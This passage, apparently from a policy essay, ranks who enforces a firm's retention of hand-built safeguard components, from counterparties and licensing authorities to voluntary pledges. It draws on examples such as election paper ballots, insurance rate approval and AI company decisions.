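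This case is weaker evidence about AI companies, because counties don't compete for voters by counting faster. A county that kept paper spent more money and time but didn't lose customers. The return to paper also took more than a decade, even though every close election produced a losing candidate with a strong motive to question the result. A company's customers and rejected applicants are rarely as well organised as losing candidates.

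### Which reasons are easiest to enforce

These cases suggest a rough order for the reasons to keep a hand-built part, from the hardest to ignore to the easiest.

| Who enforces it | What happens if a firm drops the part | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The company at the other end of a connection | Requests fail immediately | Tool interfaces, coordination between aircraft |
| An authority that controls entry to the market | It can refuse approval or a licence | Insurance rate tables, pre-trade checks |
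| An authority or court that acts afterwards | Fines or lawsuits, if someone notices | Audit logs, reasons for refusing credit |
| Customers and insurers | Lost sales or higher premiums | Credential vaults, limits on agents |
| The firm itself | Nothing, unless its managers object | Voluntary pledges, approval prompts |

The evidence is best for the bottom row. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge when it judged that the pledge put it at too great a disadvantage against competitors, and it replaced its approval prompts with a learned classifier when the classifier worked better. No outside party could require it to keep either one. Waymo's validation layer may be a counterexample, but if Waymo needs the layer to drive safely, as it claims, it keeps the layer for performance.

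There is also a fairly good argument for requiring approval before a product is sold rather than relying on penalties afterwards. A Californian insurer has to submit its rates to the commissioner, who is therefore likely to notice a forbidden formula. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons for refusing credit may never face a complaint. If the fines were the same, the insurer's expected penalty could be ten or more times larger. But authorities can approve things too easily, and Knight Capital had inadequate checks even though it was licensed.

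The rest of the ranking is conjecture, since nobody has measured how often firms drop hand-built parts under each kind of pressure. I put the company at the other end of the connection first because it can act without investigating anything or winning a case. It could still lose that power quickly if enough firms moved to a different protocol together.

Customers could also rank above courts and fines in some markets. A bank that spends $10 million a year with an AI developer can cost the developer more by leaving than Illinois can with a $3 million penalty, and it can put its demands into a contract before anything goes wrong. A person using a free chatbot has almost no such power. Insurers' rank is the most speculative, because it depends on policies they haven't yet written.
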